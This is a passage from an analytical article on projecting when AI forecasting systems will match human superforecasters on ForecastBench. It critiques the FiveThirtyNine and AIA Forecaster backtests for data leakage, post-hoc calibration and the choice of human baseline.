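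Fitting one line to both base models and scaffolded systems can make the projected date earlier. If base models improve by 0.016 a year and a scaffold adds a one-time gain of 0.010, a line from a base model to a scaffolded system two years later falls by 0.042, or 0.021 a year. If the scaffolded system is 0.017 behind the superforecasters, that line reaches their score in just under ten months. At the base models' pace, closing the gap would take almost 13 months. Extending the steeper line means assuming that developers will find another gain as large as the first scaffold's every two years.

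They may find some of it, since scaffolds are still improving. Fitting a separate line to each kind of system would still be better, but this may become harder because, according to Dominus, the Forecasting Research Institute plans to retire its Baseline leaderboard for plain models.

### Which human score, and whether it moves

The projected date depends on which human forecasters set the finish line. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested leading models on 464 Metaculus questions. The models' Brier scores appeared to beat the human crowd's, but the models did significantly worse than a group of expert forecasters. Using the crowd as the finish line would put the match in 2025 at the latest, even though the models had not yet matched the experts.

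The way researchers combine the human forecasts also affects the dates. The Bridgewater team calculated that using the mean instead of the median would have changed the superforecasters' score from 0.1110 to 0.1123 and the public's from 0.1450 to 0.1586. At an improvement of 0.016 a year, models would match superforecasters one month earlier and the public ten months earlier.

The margin for calling two scores equal can matter even more. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), Schoenegger and three coauthors reported that a group of 12 language models was about as accurate as a human crowd on 31 questions. They treated Brier scores as equivalent if they differed by no more than 0.081. FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* pointed out that the human crowd scored 0.19, so a forecaster who scored 0.25 by answering 50% to every question would also have counted as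 equal to the crowd.

#### When the humans improve too

Because ForecastBench's human score is fixed, anyone can check later whether AI has reached it. But reaching it would mean matching superforecasters as they were in 2024, and they may have improved since.

If humans are improving, the waiting time is

gap / (AI's yearly improvement − humans' yearly improvement).

With a gap of 0.020 and AI improving by 0.016 a year, AI catches up in 15 months if the humans don't improve. This grows to 20 months if they improve by 0.004 a year and to 30 months if they improve by 0.008. Each equal increase in the humans' rate of improvement adds a longer delay because it is subtracted from the rate at which the gap closes. If both sides improve at the same rate, AI never catches up. Something like this may have happened on Metaculus between 2024 and mid-2025.

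Humans can also improve suddenly by starting to use AI. In the GPT-4 Turbo experiment, the assistant improved people's accuracy by at least 24%. If superforecasters gained only a quarter as much, their score would improve from 0.081 to about 0.076, and models would need almost four more months to reach it. If superforecasters gained the full 24%, models would need over a year more.

But the AI that people consult also keeps getting better. A superforecaster who simply copied the best available system would tie with it, so AI can beat humans who have access to it only if they make its forecasts worse. People do sometimes override good advice, but a weaker forecaster can also improve a stronger one, as the AIA Forecaster did with prices from heavily traded markets. The Bridgewater team did not find the same benefit on ForecastBench's market questions:

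| Questions | AIA Forecaster | Market price | Best weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,610 from heavily traded markets | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.106 |
| 76 from ForecastBench's market questions | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.079 |

On the ForecastBench questions, the price was the weaker forecast and adding it did not help, though 76 questions are too few to be sure. A human working with AI could similarly stay ahead of AI alone for years after AI overtakes unaided humans, as long as the human knows something the AI does not. None of the dates in the opening table estimates when that advantage ends.

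### Claims that AI had already caught up

Well before July 2026, two teams announced that they had matched top human forecasts. Accepting the first claim would move the milestone to September 2024, and accepting the second would move it to November 2025.

Both claims are based on backtests, in which a system answers questions about past events while the researchers try to keep later information from it. Backtests are much faster than waiting for events to happen. However, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that later information leaks into backtests in many ways and that good results may not carry over to real forecasting.

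#### FiveThirtyNine, September 2024

In *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*, Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) introduced FiveThirtyNine, a bot they had built on GPT-4o at the Center for AI Safety. The bot searches for news, summarises the facts, and lists and weighs reasons for and against the event. It adjusts for the tendency of news to be negative and sensational, and checks its probability before answering.

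The team tested the bot on 177 Metaculus questions about events after October 2023, which they took to be the end of GPT-4o's training data. The bot could read only articles published before a cutoff date. They reported 87.7% accuracy for the bot, plus or minus 1.4 points, and 87.0% for the Metaculus crowd. They called the bot superhuman because crowds are usually more accurate than individuals.

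Even at face value, this result did not match superforecasters. Metaculus scores its Pros almost 14 points above the crowd, about the same as the gap between GPT-4o and o3.

The bot's lead over the crowd also depended on a final correction. Its raw Brier score was 0.0999, worse than the crowd's 0.0952, and improved to 0.0934 only after the team applied Platt scaling. FutureSearch, which declared its commercial interest, asked whether the bot would still have won if the crowd's forecasts had received the same correction. Even with the correction, the bot led by only 0.0018 over 177 questions. In the Bridgewater comparison with superforecasters, the difference in squared error varied by about 0.07 from question to question. With that much variation, the bot's lead is only about a third of a standard error.

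Leakage was a more serious problem. In the LessWrong discussion *AI forecasting bots incoming*, a commenter tried the team's own example question, whether Israel would attack Iran before May 2024. The commenter's first Google search, restricted to pages from before October 2023, returned an article dated August 2022. Its publisher had updated it in April 2024 with the events that the bot was supposed to predict. The commenter later found that the bot's code checked when pages were last updated, but doubted that the check was reliable.

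Another commenter described a leak that date filters can't stop. After an event, articles that predicted it attract more readers and rise in the search results. A bot that reads only articles published before the event therefore still sees too many that turned out to be right.

Danny Halawi, a coauthor of ForecastBench, found that GPT-4o's training data also covered later events than the team had assumed. It included Mike Johnson becoming speaker of the US House of Representatives in late October 2023, which was the subject of one test question. Halawi then ran the team's code on 324 questions that all opened after November 2023. The bot scored 0.195 and the crowd scored 0.141, so the bot trailed the crowd by about as much as it beat a forecaster who always answers 50%.

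Halawi published this replication informally, and at least one reader wanted a second one before trusting it. Chance does not plausibly explain the deficit of 0.054 over 324 questions, which would be more than four standard errors even if the question-to-question variation were three times the Bridgewater figure. An error in the rerun remains possible.

Live results are consistent with the replication. Metaculus's plain GPT-4o bot, which also gets news, is 22 points behind the crowd on the model leaderboard. To match the crowd, FiveThirtyNine would have had to make up all 22 points with its longer prompt.

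Users also found that FiveThirtyNine gave inconsistent answers that a careful forecaster would avoid. It put the chance of Iran having a nuclear weapon before 2030 at 35%, but before 2040 at 30%. The second probability should be at least as high as the first, because anything that happens before 2030 also happens before 2040.

#### The AIA Forecaster, November 2025

The Bridgewater team made a stronger case. In its system, ten o3 agents research each question separately, and each chooses its next search based on what it has found. A supervisor agent looks for disagreements among the ten and runs more searches to resolve them. It replaces their average forecast with its own only if it is highly confident that its own is better. Finally, the system multiplies the log odds of the result by √3, or about 1.73.

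The team ran the system on ForecastBench questions that the superforecasters had answered in July 2024:

| Questions | AIA Forecaster | Superforecasters' median | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round (498) | 0.1076 | 0.1110 | 0.15 |
| Later version of the set (602) | 0.1099 | 0.1152 | 0.09 |
| Market questions only (76) | 0.0753 | 0.0740 | 0.43 |

These are raw Brier scores, so they aren't comparable with the superforecasters' difficulty-adjusted 0.081. The three rows also aren't independent tests, because they all use human forecasts from the same exercise and the market questions are part of the first set.

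As with FiveThirtyNine, the AIA Forecaster's lead depended on the final correction. On the first set, the average of the ten agents' forecasts scored 0.1140 and the supervisor improved it to 0.1125, both worse than the superforecasters. In response to FutureSearch's objection, the Bridgewater team applied the same kind of correction to the human forecasts. The AIA Forecaster stayed ahead, even with the multiplier that gave the superforecasters their best score.

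The team took the multiplier √3 from earlier theoretical work rather than tuning it to these questions. When they learned the correction from a different set of questions, the system scored 0.1104, almost the same as the superforecasters. They also compared search tools, supervisors and types of correction on the same 498 questions behind the headline result. Choosing the best design on the test questions makes the final score somewhat better than it would be on new ones, and the system led the superforecasters by only 0.0034.

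The team examined leakage much more thoroughly than Phan and colleagues had. In one case, a search with a cutoff of July 2024 returned a company's share price from July 2025, because the page had a live price display. A language model checked the search results for such leaks, and the researchers reviewed 502 of its decisions by hand. They found 25 real leaks, of which the model had caught 16 and missed nine. (That is 5% of the sample, compared with the team's estimate of 1.65% for all search results, presumably because the sample included an unusually large share of flagged ones.)

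In a version without the supervisor and final correction, removing every flagged result changed the score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161. Replacing the forecast with 50% on every question with at least five flags gave 0.1166. These checks make it unlikely that obvious leaks produced the result. They can't rule out leaks that the checking model missed, or the search-ranking effect, which leaves nothing suspicious in an article's text.

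The same team showed how badly leakage can distort a backtest. When it replaced o3 with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, the system appeared to beat market prices on the heavily traded questions, scoring 0.1076 against the market's 0.1106 (lower is better). But the new model was better at exploiting leaks. Information from after the forecast date appeared in 17% of the system's searches but affected 57% of the questions, because the system searches many times for each one.

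A leak from o3's training data is less likely. The report gives the end of that data as October 2023 in one place and May 2024 in another, but both dates are before the superforecasters made their forecasts.

In the team's live test on prediction-market questions that closed within two weeks, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.1002 and the market price scored 0.1111. The researchers acknowledged that the sample was too small to show which was more accurate.

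The closest live comparison with superforecasters comes from ForecastBench in autumn 2025, when xAI's system and Cassi's, which is broadly similar to the AIA Forecaster, both scored 0.017 worse than superforecasters. The AIA Forecaster may have been better than both systems, but it would have had to beat them by about 0.020 to match its backtest, which is more than a year of progress at the trend rate.
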